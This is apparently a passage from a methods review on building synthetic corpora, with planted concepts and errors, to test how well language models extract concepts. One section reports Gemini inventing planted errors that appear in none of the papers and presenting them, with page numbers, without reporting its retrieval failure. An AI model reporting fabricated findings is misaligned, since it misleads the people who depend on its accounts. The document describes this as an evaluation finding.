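The guards appear to have worked in part. The model sent 38% of 165 letters to the correct final unit in invented organisations it had never seen, while a method that matches words between the letter and the unit descriptions managed 15%, so shared vocabulary alone was usually not enough to identify the unit. The yes-or-no questions were probably too easy, because Antunes and colleagues report that the two answers were nearly separable in their synthetic data. The last guard may contribute to this problem by removing the kind of ambiguous wording that real letters contain.

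A builder could plant a concept this way by writing several dozen sentences in favour of extra pay for library staff, combining them with sentences on other subjects, and checking that neither length nor the opening line predicts which letters mention pay. The text would be less repetitive than RIKER's, but the sentences would fit together less well than in a letter one person wrote from start to finish.

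### Errors planted in real papers

Builders can keep natural prose almost intact by making small changes to documents that people have already written. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. Each paper received one of each type:

- **A misspelling**, such as "efficency".
- **A reversed claim**, such as "deteriorations" in place of "improvements".
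- **An absurd phrase**, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain".

The answer key gives the page, the original words and the replacement, so the location and wording of each planted error are certain.

The researchers asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the 180 errors in 60 of the papers. They ran each condition once.

| Documents per request | Total documents | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
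| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

Gemini found 15 of 21 errors (71%) in a batch of seven papers, but under 3% in batches of eight. Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse at large batch sizes, but one extra paper is unlikely to explain the drop. Gemini had to fetch every paper from a web address, and they acknowledge that failed retrieval could explain the result. Pasting the text of the same papers directly into the prompt would show whether it does.

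Whatever the cause, Gemini returned tables in the requested format without reporting a problem. The tables gave page numbers and supposed original wording for errors such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that occur in none of the papers. They resemble the planted absurdities, which suggests that Gemini produced the kind of answer the request implied. A program can reject such findings by searching the paper for the reported words. Extracted concepts are harder to check, because a correct one may share no words with the document.

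In the smaller tests, Gemini found nine of 12 absurd phrases and six of 12 errors of every other type. Parekh and colleagues conclude that models most often miss the plausible errors, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. "Dolphin choir" also accounts for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers, so finding it once makes it easier to recognise again.

Real papers contain errors of their own. In one of the single-document tests, Gemini reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were real mistakes in the paper or Gemini had invented them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by also testing unaltered copies. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning, and had language models and code judge every clear complaint about the unaltered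 papers. Their own reviewing system, Skepthical, raised 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges rejected about 3% as clearly false. If the complaints had been scored against the planted errors alone, all 106 would have counted as false alarms.

The papers may also be in a model's training data, although the edits are not. A model that remembers the original could notice a changed word without understanding the claim, or answer from memory and overlook the change. Zubeldia and colleagues used preprints posted after the knowledge cut-offs of all their models, so the models were much less likely to have seen the originals. Familiarity with older work still mattered. GPT-5.5, with detailed instructions, found 18% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics but 58% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the models' better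 knowledge of the machine-learning literature and to errors there that general knowledge of the field could expose.

The builder also decides how hard the errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made subtler changes, including deleting important information. In the final version, the best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the paper reported all its measures. The score therefore depends on the chosen mix of errors as well as on the model. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few may not be real errors.

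For *FLAWS* (2025), language models identified the key claims of 623 papers and wrote more than 13,000 errors that would undermine them. These errors are more relevant to a paper's argument than random word swaps, which often have little to do with it. But because a model writes the edits, someone again has to check that each one does what it should.

A real document may already express the concept being planted, which is not a concern with a concept as unusual as "dolphin choir". For example, a resident's letter about Sunday opening may already mention staff pay, so the recorded prevalence of that concept will be too low if only inserted sentences are counted. The builder has to read the original letters first, or build new documents by recombining real sentences whose concepts are already known.

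## Varying length, prevalence and competing signals

A builder who assembles documents from sentences with known concepts can decide exactly how many sentences in each document express a given concept. Builders who use a language model or templates can similarly set document length, both kinds of prevalence, and the themes that compete with the concept. Changing one of these settings usually changes another.

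### Length, prevalence and the number of concept sentences

If a document has L sentences and a within-document prevalence of p, it contains pL concept sentences. For example, if 20% of the sentences in a 20-sentence letter about the library concern staff pay, the letter has 0.2 × 20 = 4 sentences on pay and 16 on other things.

This formula means that nobody can change the length alone. When a builder doubles the letter to 40 sentences, either it still has four sentences on staff pay and the prevalence falls to 10%, or the prevalence stays at 20% and the letter has eight. The builder can extend either choice into a series of documents:

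| Length | Fixed number: concept sentences | Fixed number: prevalence | Fixed prevalence: concept sentences | Fixed prevalence: prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 8 | 20% |
| 80 | 4 | 5% | 16 | 20% |

The fixed-number series shows how well a model finds the same evidence as the amount of other text grows. The fixed-prevalence series compares short and long documents with the same mix of subjects, such as brief and detailed replies to a consultation.

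In the fixed-prevalence series, coverage can rise with length even if the model gets no better at noticing each concept sentence. Suppose a model notices each concept sentence 30% of the time, independently, and needs to notice only one to report the concept. It reports the concept with probability 1 − 0.7^(pL), where pL is the number of concept sentences. This is 51% for 10-sentence documents, 76% for 20 sentences, 94% for 40 and 99.7% for 80. In the fixed-number series, the same model would score 76% at every length, so a lower score in longer documents would show that the extra text makes the concept harder to find.

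A grid that crosses several lengths with several levels of prevalence can contain both series, but the conclusion about length depends on what the analysis holds constant. Let n be the number of concept sentences, and suppose that

coverage = a + b × log L + c × log n

Because n = pL, log n equals log p + log L, and the same equation becomes

coverage = a + (b + c) × log L + c × log p

If b is −0.05 and c is 0.10, the effect of document length on coverage is −0.05 in an analysis that controls for the number of concept sentences and +0.05 in one that controls for prevalence. Both analyses are correct for the same data. The four-cell grid for LLooM shows this kind of reversal. Anyone reporting a length effect should therefore state whether they held the number of concept sentences or prevalence fixed.

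In short documents, rounding can move prevalence away from its target. In a five-sentence document, a target of 10% becomes 20% if the program rounds up to one concept sentence. The answer key should record the actual prevalence.

### How extra text affects a model

Extra text can make a concept harder to find by distracting the model or simply by making the input longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates these effects by testing five language models on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace or masked it so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

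None of these tasks is concept extraction, and newer models may lose less performance. But a corpus builder can easily copy the whitespace condition by padding one set of letters with blank space and another with sentences about parking. A drop in coverage on the blank-padded letters would be due to length, and any further drop on the letters padded with parking sentences would be due to the competing text.

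*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) sets the length and the share of relevant text independently. Its documents are logic puzzles that describe several people, for example by the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. Between 20 and 250 statements then change these details, and the model has to work out one detail about one person after the last statement. Statements that change this person are relevant, and the rest are distractors with the same form. The relevant share ranges from 5% to 95%, and a program sets the number of relevant statements to that share of the total, rounded, with a minimum of one.

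Across 22 reasoning models, length had the largest effect. GPT-5 solved every puzzle with 20 statements and 76% of those with 250, where only one other model, o3, stayed above half. However, several things changed along with length:

- **Relevant statements.** At a relevant share of 50%, the number of changes to follow rises from 10 to 125. This gives a model more opportunities for error, much as Roig's longer collections had more leases to add up.
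- **Room for reasoning.** The puzzle and the model's reasoning had to fit into 32,000 tokens together. With 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space on 268 of 350 puzzles, so its low score there says little about how well it read them.

Accuracy typically followed a U-shape as the share of relevant statements increased, and was lowest when that share was between 25% and 50%. One possible explanation is that puzzles in this range require a solver to track many relevant statements and also ignore many irrelevant ones, while puzzles outside it require mostly one or the other. Concept extraction probably doesn't follow this curve, because each extra sentence on staff pay is another chance to notice the concept, while each extra relevant statement in a puzzle is another step that can go wrong. Still, a builder who wants to know the shape of the effect needs at least three levels of prevalence,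 because two can't reveal a curve.

### Recombining real sentences

Granese, Villata and Bouveyron set the mix of subjects by formula in *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence*. They built their documents from three public collections in which each document has a single topic label: BBC News articles, Wikipedia articles and posts from online discussion groups. A program does the following:

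1. Choose K topics from the collection.
2. For each new document, pick one of these at random as the dominant topic.
3. Draw pL sentences from one article on the dominant topic.
4. Draw L(1 − p)/(K − 1) sentences from one article on each of the other K − 1 topics.
5. Keep the sentences from each article in their original order, and join the blocks end to end.

Each sentence keeps the topic label of its source. With L = 20, K = 5 and p = 0.6, the dominant topic supplies 0.6 × 20 = 12 sentences, and the other four topics supply 20 × 0.4/4 = 2 each. A document made from BBC News might have 12 sentences on business and two each on entertainment, politics, sport and technology.

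Changing K while keeping L and p fixed divides the same eight sentences among more topics:

| K | Dominant topic | Each other topic | Prevalence of each other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 sentences | 8 sentences | 40% |
| 3 | 12 sentences | 4 sentences | 20% |
| 5 | 12 sentences | 2 sentences | 10% |
| 9 | 12 sentences | 1 sentence | 5% |

This is a convenient way to make a minor concept fainter without changing the document's length or main subject. But every topic needs at least one sentence, so K cannot exceed 1 + L(1 − p), which is 9 here. The dominant topic must remain the largest, so p must be greater than 1/K. The collection must also contain at least K topics, which limits K to five for BBC News.

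The source articles also limit document length. Only about half of the BBC articles and a quarter of the discussion posts have at least the 12 sentences that the dominant topic needs. Longer documents would draw on an even smaller and less typical group of sources. Wikipedia articles have a median of about 110 sentences, so they allow much longer documents.

The formula has another useful property. On average, each topic is dominant in 1/K of the documents and minor in the rest, so its share of all the sentences in the corpus is

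p/K + (1 − p)/K = 1/K

This share does not depend on p, so a builder can concentrate a topic in a few documents or spread it thinly over many without changing the total amount of evidence for it.

However, every document contains all K topics, so the across-document prevalence of each one is always 100%. A method that assigns each document a single topic therefore has little information for separating the topics. Granese and colleagues compared methods using the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between groupings (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the BBC corpus with two topics, BERTopic scored 0.00 and the new sentence-level model they were testing scored 0.76. They attribute the low scores of document-level methods to their corpus design. The comparison shows which methods can locate topics within a document, but not which are better at discovering topics in ordinary collections.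 A builder could also vary across-document prevalence by deciding at random whether each document includes a particular topic, and filling any gap with sentences on the others.

Granese and colleagues also varied document length, using Wikipedia sentences and nine topics. They made 700 documents of 20 sentences, 350 of 40, 233 of 60 and 175 of 80, so the corpus always had about 14,000 sentences. They kept p at 0.6, so prevalence stayed fixed as length changed. Their model's score stayed between 0.46 and 0.49. This is weak evidence that length would not matter to a language model, because their model's output for each sentence depends mainly on that sentence's own words and embedding, while a language model that reads the whole document at once also has to process all the other text.

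The real prevalence may be lower than the formula implies, because a sentence can be labeled with its article's topic without expressing it. One sentence from an entertainment article reads, "So to win something like this really feels great." The model assigned it to sport, a reasonable guess from the sentence alone. If three of the 12 sentences labeled with the dominant topic are this vague, only nine of the 20 sentences express that topic, and its prevalence is 45% rather than 60%.

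### Planted topics of different strengths

Earlier test corpora of this kind come from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Models such as latent Dirichlet allocation use only word counts, so researchers can test them on artificial documents that make no sense to a human reader. For *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora*, Shi, Gerlach and colleagues (2019) made 10,000 such documents of 100 words each and varied how strongly the planted topics showed in them.

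In their basic corpus, a vocabulary of 1,000 words divides equally into ten topics, and each document has one main topic. A number c between 0 and 1 sets the strength. For each word in a document, the program makes two choices:

1. With probability c it uses the document's main topic, and otherwise it picks a topic at random.
2. With probability c it takes a word from that topic's own list, and otherwise it takes any word from the vocabulary.

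Both choices follow the planted structure with probability c². In every other case, the word comes from the main topic's list only by chance, one time in ten. The expected share of words from that list is therefore c² + (1 − c²)/10:

| Strength c | Words from the main topic's list, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 54 |
| 1 | 100 |

Each tested algorithm assigns a topic to every word, and Shi and colleagues compare these topics with the planted ones word by word. They measure the agreement with normalised mutual information:

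agreement = 2I/(H + H′)

H measures the variety of the planted topics and H′ the variety of the algorithm's topics. I measures how much the algorithm's topic for a word tells you about its planted topic. The result is 0 when it tells you nothing and 1 when the two groupings are identical. The names of the topics do not affect the score, so there is no need for a matcher. Suppose there are two planted topics with half the words each, which makes H equal to 1 bit:

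| What the algorithm does | I | H′ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the topics perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Puts 10% of each topic's words in the wrong group | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Splits each topic into two equal groups | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Puts every word in one group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that is right about 90% of the words scores only 0.53, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers.

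Shi and colleagues tested four algorithms, including two versions of latent Dirichlet allocation. Below a strength of about 0.3, none of them recovered any of the planted structure. Above that strength, their scores rose at different rates, and TopicMapping did best. Both versions of latent Dirichlet allocation did much better when the researchers set the number of topics to the correct value, ten, instead of 100, a common choice for real collections.

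Shi and colleagues suggest that topics this weak may be undetectable, as researchers have found for weak communities in networks. The failure of four algorithms does not prove this, and the documents still contain evidence of their topics. At a strength of 0.3, a document has about 18 words from its main topic's list, compared with 10 expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 3. A program given the ten lists could therefore identify the main topic much more often than by guessing. The hard part for the algorithms was probably working out the lists. A language model may similarly miss a faint concept when asked to list the themes of a corpus, yet find it when asked about it by name.

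A corpus cannot be used to rank extraction methods if they all score zero or all score close to the maximum. Builders should therefore plant concepts at several strengths and check that the methods' scores differ at some of them.

In another test, Shi and colleagues fixed the strength at 0.7 and made the documents longer, and performance improved. Prevalence was again fixed, because the share of informative words stayed the same while their number grew. They also varied the proportion of stopwords, common words such as "the" that occur equally in every topic. Scores generally fell as stopwords replaced informative words in documents of the same length.

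### Known categories across many documents

Tests should also cover the mix of concepts across a whole corpus, because people often use extraction to learn how common each theme is. Anthropic developed Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters, and has a model name the clusters and arrange them in a hierarchy.

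To test whether Clio could recover a known mix, the researchers wrote a list of broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude then produced narrower subcategories, wrote opening messages for each one and continued the conversations. The researchers varied the length, tone and language of the messages at random. They made two corpora, both spread evenly over 15 languages:

| Corpus | Conversations | Categories | Accuracy |
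|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subjects | 19,476 | 20 | 94% |
| Concerning subjects, such as illegal drug manufacturing | 19,488 | 18 | 84% |

Clio first summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories. The researchers then gave it the list of categories, and it assigned each cluster to the one that fitted best. A conversation counted as correct if its cluster was assigned to the category Claude had generated it from. Random guessing would have scored 5% on the ordinary corpus. Accuracy there ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so the language made little difference.

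These figures show that Clio's clusters rarely mixed conversations from different categories, but not that Clio would have produced those categories without being given a list of them. In a separate test without the list, Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's own categories with the planted ones and judged most of them sensible, but did not report an accuracy. Clio put many conversations about geopolitics in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology, which would not help someone looking for political discussions.

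Tamkin and colleagues give three reasons for the lower accuracy on concerning subjects:

- Claude tends to be evasive about such subjects when it analyses the conversations.
- The same tendency probably made the generated conversations worse, even though the researchers used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful.
- Some categories overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

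They did not measure how much each one contributed, but they did manually review real conversations. Clio's summaries were accurate for 98% of the 100 conversations that safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful, and for 93% of 100 randomly chosen ones. If evasiveness had seriously impaired the summaries, those of flagged conversations should have been less accurate. The problem may therefore lie more in the synthetic conversations and their categories than in how Clio summarizes conversations. Clio did name clusters of flagged conversations slightly less accurately than clusters of random ones (96% against 99%), so its errors may still explain part of the gap.

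The test provides little evidence about rare subjects, because the ordinary categories averaged 974 conversations each, or 5% of the corpus, and some subjects in real use are far less common. Clio also discards clusters below a minimum size to protect users' privacy, so a subject that came up in only a few conversations would not appear as a separate cluster, however clearly people had expressed it.

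### When another difference is more obvious

A model may overlook a planted concept because something else in the corpus is easier to detect. Suppose the library receives Spanish letters from one neighbourhood and English letters from another, and the Spanish letters mention staff pay more often. A model asked how the two sets differ might mention only the language, which is correct but doesn't help a librarian who wants to know about residents' opinions.

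*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SynD5, a benchmark with competing signals. GPT-4 and Claude wrote 54,000 texts, each with a random combination of topic, genre and language. A program used these texts to create 300 problems, each with two sets of ten texts that differ in two ways, one relevant to a stated goal and the other a distractor.

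For example, the goal might be to find how the sets differ in topic. All ten texts in set A are in English and all ten in set B are in French. Six texts in set A are about sport and six in set B are about art. The correct answer for set A is "is sports-related", and "is in English" counts as wrong even though it is true of all ten texts. The distractor (here, language) always applies to 100% of the texts, while the relevant feature (here, topic) applies to 60%, 80% or 100%.

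The tested systems use a language model to propose differences between the sets of texts. Some also use a validator, a smaller model that checks each proposal against the individual texts, and return the proposal with the most support. Claude v1.3 was the matcher. Zhong and colleagues ran every system both with the real goal and with a general request to explain how the sets differ.

| Proposing model | Validator | Correct with the goal | Correct without the goal |
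|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | No | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 12% | 2% |
| text-davinci-003 | No | 4% | 1% |

Stating the goal and using the validator each helped every system. Without the goal, a system could notice a difference and still score low, because each problem accepts only one answer and nothing in the texts indicates which of the two differences the tester wants. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and might reasonably choose the difference that applies to every text.

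Scores also depend on the strictness of the matcher. When Zhong and colleagues also accepted answers that were similar but not equivalent to the correct one, GPT-4 with the validator scored 53% with the goal and 43% without it. The systems date from 2023, so these figures are not a guide to current models. The goal and the validator also helped in a version built from *New York Times* articles, so the benefit was not limited to machine-written text.

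The distractor in SynD5 always has the same strength, so the dataset cannot show how accuracy depends on that strength. A builder could vary it by setting the relevant feature and the distractor each at 60% or 100% and testing all four combinations. If accuracy is low only when the distractor is stronger, the model is probably reporting whatever is most common. If accuracy is low whenever the relevant feature is at 60%, the feature is probably too weak to detect at that level. The same approach works within a single corpus, where the distractor could be a second concept that occurs in more of the documents or takes up more of each one.

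### Rare concepts

A method that works well on common concepts can give poor results on rare ones without making errors at a higher rate. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of the documents that contain a concept (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). In a corpus of 10,000 documents, the results depend heavily on the across-document prevalence:

| Across-document prevalence | Documents with the concept | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Precision |
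|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Precision here is the share of labelled documents that really contain the concept. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and across-document prevalence q, it is

precision = sq/(sq + f(1 − q))

At 1% prevalence, 9,900 documents lack the concept, and the method wrongly labels 5% of them. These 495 false labels far outnumber the 100 documents that contain the concept. The method labels 585 documents in all, so a researcher who counted the labels would estimate the concept's prevalence at 5.85%, nearly six times the true figure.

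A builder can test a method on a balanced corpus and use the formula to calculate its precision for rare concepts, but only if the test measures the false-positive rate accurately enough. For a precision of 90% at 1% prevalence, with the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. A balanced corpus of 100 documents has only 50 without the concept. A method with a false-positive rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of labeling all 50 correctly, in which case its measured false-positive rate would be zero. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 documents without the concept and no false positives among them.

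Sensitivity may also fall when a concept is rare, because a method that looks for recurring patterns may never list it. This effect cannot appear in a balanced corpus, where every concept is common.

Rare concepts therefore need a separate test. One approach is to keep the same documents that contain the concept and add others that do not. With 30 letters on staff pay, a corpus of 60 letters has an across-document prevalence of 50%, one of 300 has 10%, and one of 3,000 has 1%. The evidence for the concept is the same in all three, so a fall in sensitivity would come from the added letters. The fixed-number series uses the same method with sentences instead of documents.

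The largest corpus can test more than one concept. If a builder plants 100 concepts in 30 letters each, with one concept per letter, the 3,000 letters test all 100 at a prevalence of 1%. Each letter is a positive example of one concept and a negative example of the other 99, where a model could wrongly label them as present.

Such a corpus is much more sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the generator mentions staff pay in 1% of the letters that are supposed to be about something else. In the corpus of 60 letters, this is unlikely to affect any of the other 30. In the corpus of 3,000, it adds about 30 unrecorded letters to the 30 recorded ones. A method that found all 60 would then have a measured precision of only 50%, although all its labels were right.

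## Checking that the planted labels are true

When a language model writes the documents, the answer key records what the builder told the model to include, which may differ from what the model wrote. For example, a model told to mention staff pay in a letter may leave it out. Some builders never check for this, as with the synthetic answers in *MIMDE*.

### Omissions, unplanted concepts and overlaps

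Suppose a builder is planting concepts in letters about Sunday opening at the library. Three things can go wrong:

| Fault | Planted concept | Sentence in the letter | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Staff should get extra pay for Sunday work | "The librarians are always helpful, even on a busy Saturday." | The letter never mentions pay |
| Unplanted concept | People with weekday jobs need weekend hours | "I work all week, so Sunday would suit me, if the town can afford the heating." | The letter also raises the cost, which the key does not list |
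| Overlap | Staff should get extra pay for Sunday work | "Don't ask the librarians to do it for nothing." | The sentence also fits another planted concept, "the town should treat library staff fairly" |

Planted concepts that the generator omits lower measured recall. If the generator never expressed 8 of 100 planted concepts, an extractor that finds everything in the documents appears to have only 92% recall. An extractor that guesses likely concepts from the subject can score higher, because it gets credit for concepts that no document contains.

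Planting each concept in several documents makes it more likely to appear somewhere in the corpus, but doesn't make the labels of individual documents more accurate. If the generator omits a planted concept from each document with an independent probability of 20%, a concept planted in one document is missing from the corpus 20% of the time, and a concept planted in three is missing 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. In both cases, 20% of the document labels are wrong.

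Unplanted concepts lower measured precision, because correctly finding one counts as a false positive. If the documents express the 100 planted concepts and 25 others, an extractor that finds all 125 has a measured precision of 80%.

Overlaps can lower both scores. If the key labels a letter "extra pay" and the extractor labels it "fair treatment", the scorer counts one miss and one false positive, even though the extractor's reading is reasonable. Overlaps can also lower recall on the list of concepts. If 100 planted concepts include five overlapping pairs, and an extractor reports each pair as one idea, a matcher that uses each extracted concept once gives it at most 95% recall. The list from Lam and colleagues has possible overlaps, such as "taxes" and "fiscal policy". The best time to look for overlaps is before generation, when the builder can still merge or redefine concepts. A list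 of 40 concepts has 780 pairs, few enough for a person to review with a model's help.

### Counts and string tests

The simplest checks are short programs that count sentences and search for words. Counting is worthwhile because models often miss the requested length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of exact lengths between 16 and 8,192 words. The best model, o3-mini, missed by 13% on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 28% and GPT-4o by 31%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single instruction, included the requested keywords 98% of the time but wrote the requested number of sentences only 73% of the time.

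A wrong length also changes the prevalence. If a builder requests 10 sentences, two of them on staff pay, and the model writes 14 with two on that topic, the prevalence is 14% instead of 20%. The program should count the sentences, because models are poor at counting. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small open models and found that the models' estimates of their own output length became less accurate as the text grew.

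Models can also leave whole sections out of long documents. For *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write up to 500 sections in one response, some of which had to contain a given keyword, follow a given theme and begin with a given letter. The models often stopped early or jumped from the first few sections to the last. In the longest task, no model delivered more than 40 of the 100 sections that had such requirements. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a builder can avoid the problem by requesting one section at a time. Tying each requirement to a particular section also makes checking easier. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions in long drafts, scores each requirement only against the text of its own section.

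The number of requests matters less when a document has only one or two planted concepts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords, and compliance fell as the number grew. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the strongest models' compliance had not collapsed at 500 keywords, and the results depended on how hard each word was to fit into the text. A concept that suits a document's subject is probably also less likely to be left out.

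A string test can confirm that a required word is present, but not that the document expresses the intended idea. Monfared, Flek and Karimi (2026), in *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, used one to make restaurant reviews with planted aspects, such as "soup", and a planted sentiment towards each. A program rejected any sentence that lacked the exact words, and the model that had written the sentence then judged whether the sentiments were right. A different model, trained on reviews that people had labelled, acted as an outside judge:

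| Labels the outside judge confirmed | One prompt, no checks | With both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects | 44% | 78% |
| Sentiments | 73% | 80% |
| Aspects together with their sentiments | 18% | 34% |

The checked version also imitated the style of real reviews, so the checks may not account for the whole gain. Missing words can't explain the remaining 22% of disputed aspect labels, because the program had confirmed that the words were there. Either the sentences also mentioned other aspects, or they used the words in a different sense, or the judge was wrong.

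A string test is even weaker for a concept that can be worded in many ways. A search for "pay" would miss "Don't ask the librarians to do it for nothing" but match "I pay my taxes". String tests can still confirm that a sentence the generator quotes as evidence occurs in the document, or that a document meant to be indirect does not name its concept.

### A second model as judge

A language model can check whether a document expresses an idea, however it is worded. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) report unusually detailed results of such a check in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They had GPT-5 nano write 10,000 course reviews. Each prompt contained one to three of 20 aspects, such as workload or exam fairness, each with a positive, neutral or negative sentiment.

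The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a sample of 250 reviews with their 501 planted aspects and asked it to judge strictly whether the text supported each one. It marked 77% of the aspects as supported, and 42% as supported with the right sentiment. Only 59% of the reviews expressed all of their planted aspects. If these judgments are right, a perfect extractor would appear to have 77% recall when scored against the planted aspects.

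The prompt may have encouraged omissions, because it included the instruction "Do not try to cover every aspect" to make the reviews realistic. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 found every planted aspect in 30 new reviews generated from the same prompt. Aperstein and Apartsin attribute the difference to drift in large-scale generation, but they do not identify a mechanism. Checking a trial batch therefore does not replace checking a sample from the finished corpus.

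One published example, from the tests used to refine the prompt, has two faults. The planted aspects are a negative view of the lecturer and a positive view of the course's relevance. The review calls the course useful but never mentions the lecturer. It also complains that "peer chat helped more than the actual course materials". Materials and peer interaction are both among the 20 aspects, but the answer key for this review includes neither.

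The builders partly caused the second fault. To vary the reviews, they added background details about the course to each prompt, and one detail here was that discussion with other students helped more than the official materials. Other details concerned software, feedback and prerequisites, which are also on the list of aspects. The corpus therefore probably contains many unplanted aspects, but nobody has counted them because the checks covered only planted ones.

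This makes the extraction scores hard to interpret. When GPT-5.2 had to choose from the 20 aspects without seeing the planted labels, it found 31% of the planted ones. Its reported scores imply that only about 21% of its choices were planted, but some of the others may have been present in the text anyway. The result also depended heavily on the question. When GPT-5.2 was given the planted aspects to confirm, it found support for 77% of them. It may have accepted weak evidence in that task, or left out minor points when choosing for itself.

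The checking model also makes mistakes, and a builder can measure them by planting errors in labels assigned by people. Aperstein and Apartsin did this with real student feedback. They paired each review with the correct human labels, with a version that reversed the sentiments, and with a version that added an aspect not in the text. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper checker, accepted 69% of the correct labels and rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the added aspects. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.62, so the agreement does not depend on using a checker from the same developer as the generator.

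These error rates can correct an estimate of label quality. If a checker accepts a share *a* of true labels and a share *b* of false ones, then

true share = (accepted share − b)/(a − b)

If a checker accepts 90% of true labels and 10% of false ones, and it accepts 82% of the labels in a corpus, the share of labels that are true is (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 90%. This calculation works only if the builder measures the checker's error rates on documents similar to those in the corpus.

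GPT-4.1 mini checked the roughly 20,000 labels across all 10,000 reviews for about $1.70, roughly four times the $0.44 it cost to generate the reviews. Aperstein and Apartsin estimate that human annotation of the same labels would cost about $5,000.

### What human readers find

People can check the labels by reading all of a small corpus or a sample of a large one. Lam and colleagues read all 160 of their paragraphs. For the course reviews, three annotators read a set of 300 with 610 planted aspects. They saw the name of each aspect but not its planted sentiment. A majority of them found the aspect in 70% of cases, and the annotators' sentiment matched the planted one in 38%.

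These totals are close to the 77% and 42% from GPT-5.2, but opposite errors on individual labels can cancel out. The human and model judgments about whether an aspect was present agreed only 76% of the time. Even in the quarter of the sample with the highest model scores, where the model had accepted every aspect and sentiment, the annotators found only 79% of the planted aspects. Keeping only the reviews that pass a model's check would therefore still leave many apparent omissions.

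Some types of label are harder to confirm than others. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) built *DeepStress* to test how AI search agents cope with bad sources. A model writes each search result, and the researchers control whether it looks trustworthy, is relevant to the search and is factually correct. Three annotators made 100 judgments on 50 of these search results. They agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factual accuracy.

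The disagreements about accuracy were nearly all of one kind:

| Intended label | Judgments | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 69 | 13 (19%) |
| Factually incorrect | 31 | 1 (3%) |

One plausible reason is that a single error makes a document incorrect. Concept labels have a similar asymmetry in the other direction. One sentence is enough to show that a letter mentions staff pay, but confirming that it does not requires reading every sentence. Labels that record an absence therefore take more work to check, and these are the labels that unplanted concepts make wrong.

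Rousseau and colleagues did not have the annotators check relevance, because they consider it correct by construction. To produce an irrelevant document, their program gives the generator material for an unrelated question. This is a good reason to trust the "irrelevant" labels, but a document meant to be relevant could still fail to match the search.

Human validation can confirm planted labels only if readers check the labels themselves, because a fluent text can still be mislabeled. For *ABCD-LINK*, Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) had a model write news articles and peer reviews and record which of its sentences corresponded to sentences in an existing document. People then rated samples of the synthetic texts for qualities such as fluency, coherence and specificity, but did not check whether the recorded links were real.

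The same project used a better check on its real documents. Annotators had judged only the links that a program suggested, so Basch and colleagues had every link labelled in about 10% of the document pairs to see what the suggestions missed. The best method for suggesting links had found 77% of those in news articles and 59% of those in peer reviews. Someone checking a synthetic corpus could also compare each document in a small sample with the full list of concepts. This would reveal unplanted concepts and overlaps as well as omissions.

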